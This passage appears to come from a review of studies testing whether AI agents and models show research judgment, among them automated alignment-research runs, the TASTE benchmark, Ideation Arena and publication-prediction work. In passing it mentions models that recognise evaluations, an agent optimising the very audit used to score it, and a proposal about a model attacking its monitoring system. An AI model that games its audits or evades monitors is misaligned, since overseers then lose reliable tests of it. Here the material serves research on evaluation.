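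They then tested whether human ideas were useful as starting points. In 30 runs the agents had to implement one human idea first, then improve or abandon it. In another 30 they chose their own direction. Both sets of runs reached similar scores, and giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

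That conclusion is narrower than it seems, because a "research direction" in this experiment was a training technique for a failure that people had already chosen, tested on benchmarks they had also chosen. Nobody, human or AI, could propose that deception benchmarks were the wrong thing to optimise. Chen and colleagues also note that the experiment doesn't test whether human ideas help in general, because the agents in both groups had read the same survey of published work. The agents relied heavily on that literature, and on sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a single 2023 paper.

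The result also differs from that of the weak-to-strong project, where assigned directions did help. The two projects used different tasks, models and preparation, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

In one side experiment, an AI judge did influence which methods the agents pursued. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which agents could only try methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the Petri audits, however, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy, so novelty did not reliably predict which method would generalise in these two cases.

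In the study's trial closest to real use, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best dataset it produced in about 60 hours had some 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. The agent was optimising the Petri audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues rejected any dataset that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation. Such recognition had made the deception result in the earlier example uninformative, and the agent avoided the problem here because people had foreseen it and added a check.

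Agents in this kind of search can't work on a failure unless someone has built a test for it. Chen and colleagues list this first among the ways such automation could go wrong, and suggest training a model to forecast which new failures the next generation of models will show. The training data would come from past generations, whose failures researchers already know. The forecaster would make part of the judgment that people made in this study when they picked the ten failures, and researchers could eventually check its forecasts against the failures that new models showed.

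### Questions without a benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions that came without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, had an agent work on each, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. They call this design a shadow evaluation. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs, and were asked to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a top machine-learning conference.

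One question, about alignment, was whether a model's persona, a stable pattern in how it behaves, can be broken down into traits that researchers control by editing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm has to work without access to the correct answers.

The agents handled the engineering without help, except for one software bug that the team had to patch. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented results in the final papers. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

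David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the persona paper. The agent had studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and gave no good reason for choosing them. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words, which Africa called potentially circular. Besides these problems of soundness, he couldn't tell what the work was for, since its main result was that editing weights did no better in a fair comparison than an existing technique, steering the model's internal activations. In a side note, he wrote that the agent had missed the point of his own team's paper, which was to create a space of personas that people could search and use in later training. The agent had been told in its instructions why personas matter for safety, but it still didn't produce a result that someone working on safety could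 use.

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the other paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "proof by example". The agent's fallback method closely resembled published ones. It beat two established detectors on data the agent had altered. It performed much worse on real changes in data, and the paper didn't compare it with those detectors there.

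The papers were also unsound in places, badly written and, in Nguyen's view, mostly unoriginal, so the rejections are not a clean measure of how well agents judge relevance. Both reviewers gave the papers 2 out of 4 for significance, no lower than the scores they gave for quality.

The agents' decisions during the project are more informative. Both authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. The agents then dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days documenting a negative result. Each used less than half of its budget for model calls. The agents showed poor research taste in deciding whether a failed small test should end an idea or lead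 to a better test.

The agents also had an AI judge, a separate copy of the model that refereed each draft without seeing the work behind it. It never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked traits and the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the stricter AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well.

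Africa and the AI reviewer seem to have disagreed about whether one finding mattered. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. The persona agent found that a model could pick up the style of such answers without the broader misbehaviour. Africa thought this was significant because it went against expectations. In its final report, the AI reviewer dismissed what appears to be the same result, or a closely related one, as "close to definitional". Both accepted the measurement but disagreed about whether it was surprising. A single case can't show who was right or how often such disagreements occur.

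The study has other weaknesses. It covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures, though this agent found a real dataset to work with. They plan further runs with stronger models.

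Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in the ten-failure study, where people had already decided what would count as success. It beat the ideas of 28 researchers there, but wrote two clearly inadequate papers when it had to define success itself. The tasks differed in other ways too. In the ten-failure study, an agent got a score after each half-hour training run and could try again, which would help any researcher, regardless of their research taste.

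### Who sets priorities inside a laboratory

Unlike these experiments and demonstrations, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes everyday work at a company that wants to automate its research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The company says it now has an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says people still choose what to work on and which findings deserve a follow-up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

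OpenAI offers some data with this statement. It sorted the text that its coding agents produced into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. Agents also needed a lot of steering on longer tasks. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

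The amount of text is a poor measure of influence, though. Writing code takes thousands of words, while a recommendation about which of five experiments to run next may take one sentence and determine a week of work. Agents at OpenAI also analyse experiments, so a person who decides which results to pursue may be relying on an agent's account of them. Better measures would be how often researchers ask agents what to work on, how often they follow the advice, and how the projects turn out, but OpenAI doesn't report those figures.

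## Tests against the preferences of expert researchers

TASTE, a benchmark that Baig and colleagues released in August 2026, measures how often AI models pick the same proposal as experienced researchers when choosing between two experimental AI safety projects. The best of 19 models matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the 92 pairs, barely better than guessing. Other researchers matched them about 77% of the time. Both figures depend a good deal on how the pairs were created.

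### Where the proposals came from

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The proposals covered three areas: AI control (keeping AI systems harmless even in adversarial conditions), model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them) and scalable oversight (supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors). Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote a question that might have prompted it. One question concerns prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It describes defences that score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks after deployment. The team then added some questions of their own and discarded others, leaving 45.

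Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Language-model graders cut each set to 20, and an agent chose three of those, with some human feedback, partly by how closely they resembled the human proposals. A final round of rewriting turned each of the resulting 135 proposals into a dense text of a few hundred words. One concerns whether a model can attack its monitoring system more successfully if it has seen how the system behaves in use, including its response time, than if it has only read the specification.

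All 135 proposals therefore came from one model and one procedure, and language models had already removed the ones they considered weak. This means TASTE gives a model judge no credit for rejecting bad proposals that the earlier graders caught. The remaining proposals differ in ways those graders missed or thought unimportant, so the benchmark probably understates how useful a model would be for judging unfiltered proposals.

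### What the researchers agreed about

The ten researchers came from the MATS research fellowship and Constellation, an independent research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Baig and colleagues asked them to imagine they were mentors choosing projects for the next fellows. A score of 1 meant a typical language-model idea, 3 meant something a research fellow might suggest over lunch, and 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. Baig and colleagues also asked them to ignore small, fixable problems, such as the choice of dataset, and to judge each idea on its merits instead of on how well it answered the question.

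Four researchers independently scored the three proposals for each question and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. The two pairs never talked to each other, so the team could check whether someone who had not heard a pair's discussion would share a preference held by one of its members. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of a researcher in the other pair.

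| Confidence of the first researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

On an ordinary pair of proposals, then, one experienced researcher's opinion was almost no help in predicting another's. Discussion did not change that overall. It helped only in the fewer than one in five comparisons where a researcher still felt strongly confident afterwards. The improvement there, from 59% to 68%, is based on about 60 comparisons. The 68% is clearly above chance, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from discussion. Averaging two partners' original scores, without discussion, gave 57%, which is some evidence that they learned something by talking.

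Baig and colleagues used these results to decide which preferences to keep. They used only scores that researchers gave with strong confidence after discussion, and required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. For proposals answering the same question, requiring this gap raised agreement from 68% to 83%, though on only 18 comparisons. Because there were so few of these pairs, the team also paired proposals that one researcher had scored for different questions. The same filter raised agreement on those from 64% to 79%. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

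The expert agreement figure of 77% is probably too low. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took one score for each proposal from the researchers outside the original discussion and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. The two scores could therefore come from different researchers, and if one marks more strictly than the other, the order can reverse even when they agree on which proposal is better. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs are dropped under the cap, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when the team dropped them at random.

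The labels also came mostly from two of the ten researchers. One supplied 38 of the 92 and the other 27, while four researchers supplied none because they rarely or never combined strong confidence with a large enough gap. Other researchers did check these labels, but a model that shared those two people's tastes would still have done well on TASTE, while a model with good but different tastes would not.

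### How the models did

In the standard test, a model read the researchers' instructions and two proposals, then estimated the probability that a particular researcher had preferred the first. Baig and colleagues averaged its answers over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the original questions. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored highest, at 60%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%, and Grok 4.5 scored 58%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other benchmarks, scored 51% and 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%.

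Random guessing would average 46 right answers out of 92, with a standard deviation of √(92 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.8. The chance band extends 9.4 answers on either side of that average, from 37 to 55, or roughly 40% to 60%. Fable 5 got about 55 right. Every other model scored inside the band, and chance could also explain the difference between most of them and Fable 5.

Luck is another reason for caution about the top score, which can't show on its own that Fable 5 has any research taste. If nineteen people each tossed a coin for every one of the 92 pairs, the luckiest would typically get about 60% right. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of luck, because the models tend to make similar choices, while the coin tosses would be independent.

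Better evidence comes from varying Fable 5's reasoning effort. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest. When it scored each proposal without seeing the alternative, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both tests. These results are only suggestive, because a gain of twelve points is about eleven pairs and both tests use the same labels.

Fable 5 also did well on the 52 pairs that don't contain any of the four most common proposals. It scored 62% on them, while the estimate for researchers fell to about 70%. This narrowed the gap from 17 points to 8, but 52 pairs are too few to estimate either percentage precisely. Doubtful labels don't explain the whole gap, because Fable 5 still agreed with the label only 64% of the time on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported it.

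Small changes to the instructions affected scores as much as the choice of model did. Without the researchers' rubric, Fable 5 scored 46%. When Baig and colleagues asked models for their own judgment instead of a prediction of someone else's, Opus 5 went from 51% to 62%, Sonnet 5 from 52% to 46%, and Fable 5 stayed at 60%. TASTE scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

Adding examples of earlier ratings raised Kimi K3's score to 66%, the highest of these scores, but barely changed Fable 5's and lowered Opus 5's. The models' explanations suggest that they used the examples mostly to learn individual researchers' scoring habits. In one explanation, a model described a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and listed the techniques that person tends to mark down. Learning these habits is a reasonable way to predict a researcher's scores, but it wouldn't help anyone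 decide what to work on, so Baig and colleagues left the examples out of the main test.

### What the models got wrong

Some models gave different answers when the two proposals swapped places. Qwen3.7-Max was the most sensitive to order, and its stated probability moved by 25 percentage points on average. Much of this was inconsistency unrelated to order, because repeating the question in the same order moved its answer by 16 points. For Fable 5, both figures were about 4 points. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate, even though the test averages each model's answers over both orders.

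Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That figure is for the version of the test that shows the questions, while the model's overall score of 60% combines results from that version and one that hides them. The two figures therefore can't be used to calculate its accuracy on the other 18 pairs, and the 23% given by (0.60 × 92 − 0.69 × 74) / 18 is not valid. The full results for Fable 5 are as follows.

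| | Questions shown | Questions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 74 pairs from different questions | 69% | 61% |
| 18 pairs from the same question | 31% | 47% |

So the correct figure for the 18 pairs is 31%, and Fable 5 got about 62% of all 92 pairs right when it was shown the questions. The low score on the 18 pairs could still be bad luck, although 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on them when they could see the question. For the five models the team studied most closely, hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points on average. Researchers had no special difficulty with these pairs and agreed with the labels 82% of the time.

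The models' explanations suggest a cause. When two proposals answered the same question, a classifier judged that 42% of the explanations rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions were different. The models did this despite instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its question. Researchers sometimes count a close fit to the question against a proposal. In one discussion, a researcher disliked the simplest proposal because it was "just executing the prompt", while his partner defended it as a necessary first step.

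Rewarding literal answers affects more than a judge's benchmark score. If someone asks an agent how to make a model less deceptive on a given test, the most literal answer is a method that lowers the model's deception score. A better answer might be an experiment to check whether the test measures deception at all. A judge that rewards literal answers will rate the method higher and repeat any mistake in the question.

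Baig and colleagues also had five models compare each pair separately on importance, tractability and novelty. For importance, the models judged whose results would matter more for making advanced AI systems safer, which is close to this reference's definition of relevance. Their importance ratings correlated much more strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) than with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). With 92 pairs, the lower correlations with the researchers' labels can't be distinguished from zero.

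Novelty showed the opposite pattern. The models' ratings of it barely correlated with their own preferences, but their correlations with the researchers' labels ranged from 0.36 to 0.51. The researchers apparently cared about novelty, while the models could often tell which proposal was more novel but did not use this when choosing. On tractability, both models and researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the model considered harder to complete.

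Models may misjudge importance, or the researchers' labels may mostly reflect novelty and quality, with importance playing a smaller part. In the second case, neither a high nor a low score on TASTE would be strong evidence of how well a model judges relevance. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers scored each proposal as a whole and never rated importance separately. The two models with the highest scores, Fable 5 and Kimi K3, also gave the importance ratings closest to the labels. This fits the first explanation slightly better, but two models are too few to provide much evidence.

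### Objections to the comparison

The researchers in TASTE could discuss the proposals with each other, which the models could not do. The researchers needed the discussion, since they agreed only 53% of the time before it. TASTE shows that a model working alone does worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals with a colleague. "Models perform worse than human researchers" is too broad a summary, because TASTE doesn't show that a model has worse taste than a researcher working alone.

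The design is reasonable because the discussions were short and a reasoning model can consider both sides of an argument by itself. Raising its thinking budget is a more natural way to give it that opportunity than scripting a conversation between two copies. Fable 5's improvement with effort fits this defence. However, most of the other models gained nothing reliable from thinking longer, so discussion might help them where extra thinking did not. Experiments would need to test discussion directly to find out whether it makes AI judges more reliable.

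Both the researchers and the models also worked quickly. For every five questions, researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or ten minutes per proposal. The models answered from the text they were given, without searching the literature. A mentor about to commit two people for four months would take longer than either.

More time and a search tool would have settled some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues also used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from the recordings. It attributed 9% of them to one researcher not knowing about earlier work and 6% to text that confused both researchers. Together with the misreadings, that is about a third. The larger group, disagreements about how techniques or future systems would behave and about what to value, might remain however much the researchers read. Longer reviews could therefore raise both the agreement between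 researchers and the accuracy of models, and it's hard to say which would rise more.

A small trial in December 2025 suggests that a quick review can establish little. Baig and colleagues picked two machine-written proposals from 40, tidied them up, and entered them in the real selection round for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that a machine had written them. The team concluded that models can produce proposals that look comparable to human ones in a review of up to 30 minutes. They attributed this partly to the quality of the proposals and partly to the limits of a short review.

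A deeper objection is that the researchers can agree and still be wrong. Checking each preference against researchers outside the discussion guards against opinions that two partners talk each other into and nobody else would share, but not against opinions that all ten held beforehand. The team recruited them through only two institutions, some had a background in the Fellows Program, and all ten graded proposals as if they were its mentors. If their whole community overrates a line of work, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, filtering for agreement will keep that mistake and discard dissenting judgments.

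For this reason, the benchmark is a more convincing test of whether a model can stand in for a researcher than of whether it has good judgment. A model that scored 80% could probably replace a colleague's first opinion on a proposal. Finding out how good that opinion is requires other evidence, for example from running the proposed experiments, as Kanke's rTaste does.

### Two studies outside safety

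AI judges have done better in two studies of ordinary computer science. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a system to write machine-learning proposals and used a language model to grade them. To check the grades, they had two experts score 50 proposals from nine systems on seven qualities, including clarity, soundness, novelty and impact. The two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56. Of the five language models tested as judges, the best three gave scores that correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are a reasonable proxy for experts.

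The comparison slightly favours the judges, because the average of two experts' ratings is less noisy than one expert's rating and so easier to match. If two experts correlate at 0.56, a third expert of the same quality should correlate with their average at about 0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2), or 0.63. The judges were slightly below that. But with only 50 proposals, the uncertainty is much larger than this difference, so it is fair to conclude that the judges were roughly as good as an expert.

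The scores don't isolate importance, though, because they average over qualities such as clarity and specificity, which a reader can assess just by reading the proposal. The study's "relevance" score also gives credit for directly addressing the given problem, and favoring proposals that do this hurt models on TASTE.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, by a different team from the one that studied the ten alignment failures. Chen and Zhao's team gave 24 systems the titles and abstracts of a published paper's references and asked each system to propose a new method. Then 105 computer science researchers compared anonymous proposals in pairs, casting more than 6,000 votes. To judge overall quality, they chose the proposal in each pair that they would rather invest time and resources in.

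Fourteen models then judged the same pairs. Their accuracy in judging overall quality ranged from 59.5% for GPT-4o, an old model, to 72.6% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with most between 62% and 66%. Random guessing would have scored 50.6%. A model earned half a point when the experts' vote on a pair was tied.

These results are hard to compare with the experts' agreement among themselves, because Chen and colleagues report two figures for it that don't fit together. The first is that experts agreed 56.8% of the time, which would make nearly every judge better than an expert. The second is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If ties count as half votes, agreement of 56.8% would normally go with an alpha of about 0.15, and an alpha of 0.61 with agreement of about 77%.

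The lower figure for expert agreement, 56.8%, probably isn't directly comparable with the models' scores. If experts agreed with each other that rarely on these pairs, a single expert would pick the better proposal about 68% of the time (0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.57), and even a perfect judge could match one expert's vote no more often than that. Two of the models scored above 68%. The pairs that several experts voted on may have been harder than the rest, or the two measures may count ties differently. If the true agreement rate is nearer 77%, as on TASTE, then the models scored somewhere between guessing and expert agreement. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably reproduce expert preferences.

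### Why the judges did better there

The higher scores in *Ideation Arena* than on TASTE are not explained by more capable models, since the judges in *Ideation Arena* were mostly older. Claude Opus 4.5 took both tests and scored 64.6% in *Ideation Arena* and 54% on TASTE. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score in *Ideation Arena*, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the lowest on TASTE.

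Cleaner labels don't explain the difference either. TASTE was filtered to keep confident preferences and clear gaps, which should have made it easier, if anything, and *Ideation Arena* had no such filter.

Much of the difference is probably due to how much the proposals varied. The systems in *Ideation Arena* ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, with Elo ratings between 675 and 1,294. A system rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time. Suppose every system met every other equally often, and someone always picked the proposal from the higher-rated system without reading either one. Based on the published ratings, this person would agree with the experts about 72% of the time, as often as the best judge did.

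The judges didn't know the ratings, but a system's quality was easy to see from its proposals. The leading systems wrote full proposals with equations, algorithms and experimental plans, while the weakest wrote something closer to an abstract. Chen and colleagues found that the experts' view of overall quality was closely tied to how specific a proposal was, so a judge can do well in such a test by recognising a thorough proposal. *IdeaScientist* also compared the output of nine different systems. On TASTE, every proposal came from the same procedure, in the same format and at about the same length, so this clue was missing.

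The experts were also looking for different things. Baig's researchers were told to judge the concept rather than the writing, and the proposals they compared had a fixed level of polish. Their confidence presumably came from something less visible, such as whether anyone would learn something new from the experiment. In the other two studies, each system started with a research problem or a set of related papers, and both proposals in a pair addressed the same one, which left less room for disagreement about which problem was worth solving. That can't fully explain the results, because Fable 5 did better on TASTE when the two proposals answered different questions.

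Alignment research may also be harder to judge. A proposal for a better image classifier succeeds if accuracy goes up on existing data, and models have been trained on many papers about such attempts. The value of a safety proposal can depend on how systems that nobody has built yet will behave, and Baig's researchers often disagreed about that. This would be the most important explanation if true, but nobody can yet separate it from the others, because the studies differ in subject, spread of quality and instructions all at once.

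Some of this weakness appears in computer science too. The experts in *Ideation Arena* also voted on significance, or which proposal addressed the more important problem. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 72.6% on overall quality but 65.7% on significance, where the other judges scored between 56% and 63%. The experts were also less sure about significance, declaring ties in 19% of pairs, compared with 11% for overall quality. When the systems were of similar strength and the judges chose a winner, they picked the longer proposal as more significant 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the experts. The judges' difficulty isn't limited to significance, since they did even worse on feasibility.

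A fairly simple experiment would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could repeat the TASTE procedure on ordinary machine-learning questions, using the same generator and filters, with experts from that field. If models scored around 70%, the difficulty would be specific to alignment. If they stayed near 55%, the difficulty would be in choosing between proposals that look equally good as written. A lab in any field that used a model to choose among its own model's ideas would then have the same problem.

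## Tests against the later record: publication, citations and what researchers did next

Journals and citation databases allow much larger tests of an AI judge than TASTE does, because they cover millions of finished papers. TASTE relied on researchers who could spare only ten minutes per proposal, while each entry in the later record reflects choices that several people made with more time and more at stake.

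### Which judgments predict publication

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) tested whether a model's verdict on a finance paper predicts journal editors' later decisions. The researchers took papers from the 2024 annual meeting of the American Finance Association and six 2024 meetings of the National Bureau of Economic Research, because these conferences host the version people saw at the time. GPT-4o, whose training data end three months before the first meeting, read each paper in full.

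The three-sentence prompt asked for a referee report, a recommendation, an overall score from 0 to 100, and scores from 0 to 10 for originality, significance, correctness and exposition. Correctness meant whether the analysis, design and interpretation were convincing, so it included soundness. Significance meant how important the question was and how much the paper would contribute if its results were right, which is close to relevance. Lu and colleagues averaged four separate runs for each paper, then checked which papers had appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years. They found that 18 of the 276 papers in the main analysis had done so.

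A paper with an overall score one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear there, a rise of 2.9 percentage points from a base rate of 6.5%. This estimate allows for the authors' universities, publication records and editorial posts. The table shows how well each score predicted publication when Lu and colleagues tested it separately. A coefficient of 0.69 means that a score one standard deviation higher doubles the odds of publication, and 0 means no relation. The figure in brackets is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Chance alone rarely produces values above 2 or below −2.

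| Score | GPT-4o, finance | GPT-4o, accounting | GPT-5, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.50 (2.39) | 1.56 (2.23) | 0.81 (1.88) |
| Correctness | 0.69 (2.00) | 1.51 (2.09) | 0.68 (2.31) |
| Exposition | 0.67 (2.68) | 1.27 (1.94) | 0.49 (1.71) |
| Originality | −0.07 (−0.33) | 0.90 (1.62) | −0.15 (−0.66) |
| Significance | −0.14 (−0.56) | −0.24 (−0.37) | 0.39 (1.33) |

Lu and colleagues conclude that language models "can check whether research is right, but not whether it matters". They also gave GPT-4o a published guide for referees. According to the guide, most submitted papers are correct and the decision often depends on importance. The model's ratings of originality and significance still didn't predict publication, and its overall score no longer did. They think the guide described what to look for but didn't supply the judgment the model needed.

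Eighteen published papers are too few for such a firm conclusion. The 95% range for GPT-4o's significance coefficient runs from about −0.6 to 0.35, so the data don't exclude a modest ability to recognise significance. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the coefficients for correctness and significance differ by 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. For GPT-5, a newer model, the range for significance is about −0.2 to 0.96. This includes the estimate for correctness, so GPT-5 might judge significance as well as it judges correctness, or not at all. The accounting column is based on 41 papers, five of which reached a leading journal.

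A conference had also selected all of these papers. If the organisers had turned down papers on minor questions, the rest would be fairly similar in importance, and no referee could predict much from the remaining differences. Human referees didn't score the same papers, so we don't know whether they would have done better. The result for correctness also doesn't prove that GPT-4o found real errors, because careful authors may both do rigorous work and write papers that look rigorous.

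### Why the test needs old models

Lu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o was simply recalling which papers had succeeded. In a fresh session, they gave it each paper's title and authors and asked for the publication status. It answered that it didn't know for 90% of the papers. It claimed publication more often for unpublished papers than for published ones, which suggests it was guessing. Allowing for these claims barely changed the overall coefficient. The publication dates are better evidence against recall, because even the earliest publication went online after GPT-4o's training data ended.

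Prior exposure to the papers was harder to rule out for GPT-5, because its training data run to September 2024 and it named the correct journal for four finance papers. Lu and colleagues removed the two known to have been submitted or online before that date.

This precaution also means the test's results are always out of date. The papers must be newer than the model's training data, and the journals then need two more years to decide. For a model whose training data ended this autumn, the results would arrive in late 2028. GPT-4o is several generations old, and nobody can yet run a clean version of this test on the newest models tested on TASTE.

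### Leaning towards approval

GPT-4o gave nearly all the papers similar overall scores. They averaged 81.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4, although fewer than 7% of the papers reached a leading journal. The ranking was informative, but a rule such as "accept anything above 75" would have accepted almost every paper.

Ho and colleagues found similar leniency when models had to answer yes or no. Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026, leaving out the results. They labeled proposals sound or unsound based on the soundness scores reviewers gave the finished papers, and dropped papers with intermediate scores. Twelve models judged whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis. On average they approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones.

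Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The approval rate fell to 20% for unsound proposals, but also to 36% for sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had balanced the two kinds of error best under the ordinary prompt, now rejected every proposal. The stricter prompt helped Claude Opus 4.6, which rejected 72% of the unsound proposals, up from 28%, and still approved 66% of the sound ones.

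Suppose an automated lab has 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are sound. With the ordinary prompt, an average model approves about 184 sound proposals and 592 unsound ones. Sound proposals then make up 24% of those approved, compared with 20% before screening. With the strict prompt that share rises to 31%, but the model rejects 128 of the 200 sound proposals.

The models could detect clearly bad methods. When Ho and colleagues inserted experiments that plainly didn't fit the hypothesis into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, though it was less sensitive to subtler flaws. An AI evaluator that could consult the literature was still lenient, approving 66% of the unsound proposals even in its most balanced setting.

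The reviewers had seen results that the models had not, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. One researcher judged each proposal. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that the researchers called unsound.

The experts were also stricter than the reviewers. The percentages that Ho and colleagues publish work out to 119 of the 327 proposals coming from papers with high soundness scores, and the experts rejected 50 of these. A single expert may be wrong, but some studies probably look sound only once the results are in. To that extent, judging proposals by the later record gives credit for qualities that nobody could have seen in them.

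### Judges trained on journal rankings

Examples might convey what a field considers important even if instructions can't. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on examples of where papers had been published. With the help of experts, they sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They then trained a model on thousands of short research pitches (4,479 for management), each labelled with the tier of the journal that had published it, to assign the correct label a higher probability.

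Each pitch gave only the research question and its theoretical framing. Gong and colleagues had removed the methods, results and names, so the model couldn't succeed by checking whether the analysis was right.

The test pitches came from papers published after June 2025. The 120 management pitches were divided equally among the tiers, so guessing would score 25%. The best trained model, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 59%. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 42% by majority vote on the 89 pitches where the vote wasn't tied. In the other seven fields, which had no human panel, the best trained models scored between 55% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology.

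So a research question alone contains some information about where the paper will be published, and a small model can learn to use it. This makes Lu and colleagues' conclusion look too broad, because a model whose significance ratings are uninformative may still be able to learn what editors in a field value.

But much of the trained model's advantage came from learning how to use the four labels. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the eleven general models never used the lowest tier. The editors, who had not seen thousands of labelled examples as the trained model had, agreed moderately well about the order of the pitches but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

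The gap was much smaller when models only had to pick the better of two pitches. GPT-5.2 was right 79% of the time with no special training, while GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time before training and 84% after. The editors didn't take this version of the test, so it isn't clear whether the trained model would still have beaten them. Untrained models scored much higher here than on TASTE, probably because the pitches in each pair differed more in quality, as the items did in *Ideation Arena*.

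The four tiers in management contained only 19 journals, so the trained models may have learned which topics and theories are typical of particular journals. Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't explain the results, because untrained models have presumably been exposed to plenty of text about journal prestige and still score near chance on the four tiers. But untrained models haven't seen the training examples, which link such cues to tiers.

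Their other experiments give mixed evidence on whether the models learned more than style. When they cut the pitches to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55% to 49%, so it had learned more than phrasing. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33%. After training on management alone, GPT-4.1 averaged only 38% in the other seven fields. Fields value different things, but a general sense of importance should have carried over better. Training on some journals in each tier and testing on others would show more directly whether a model had learned more than house styles.

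One result supports using such judges to sort large numbers of pitches. The trained models averaged about 95% accuracy across the eight fields on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Gong and colleagues propose letting the model judge these pitches and sending the rest to people, but they don't propose replacing peer review.

### Judges trained on citations

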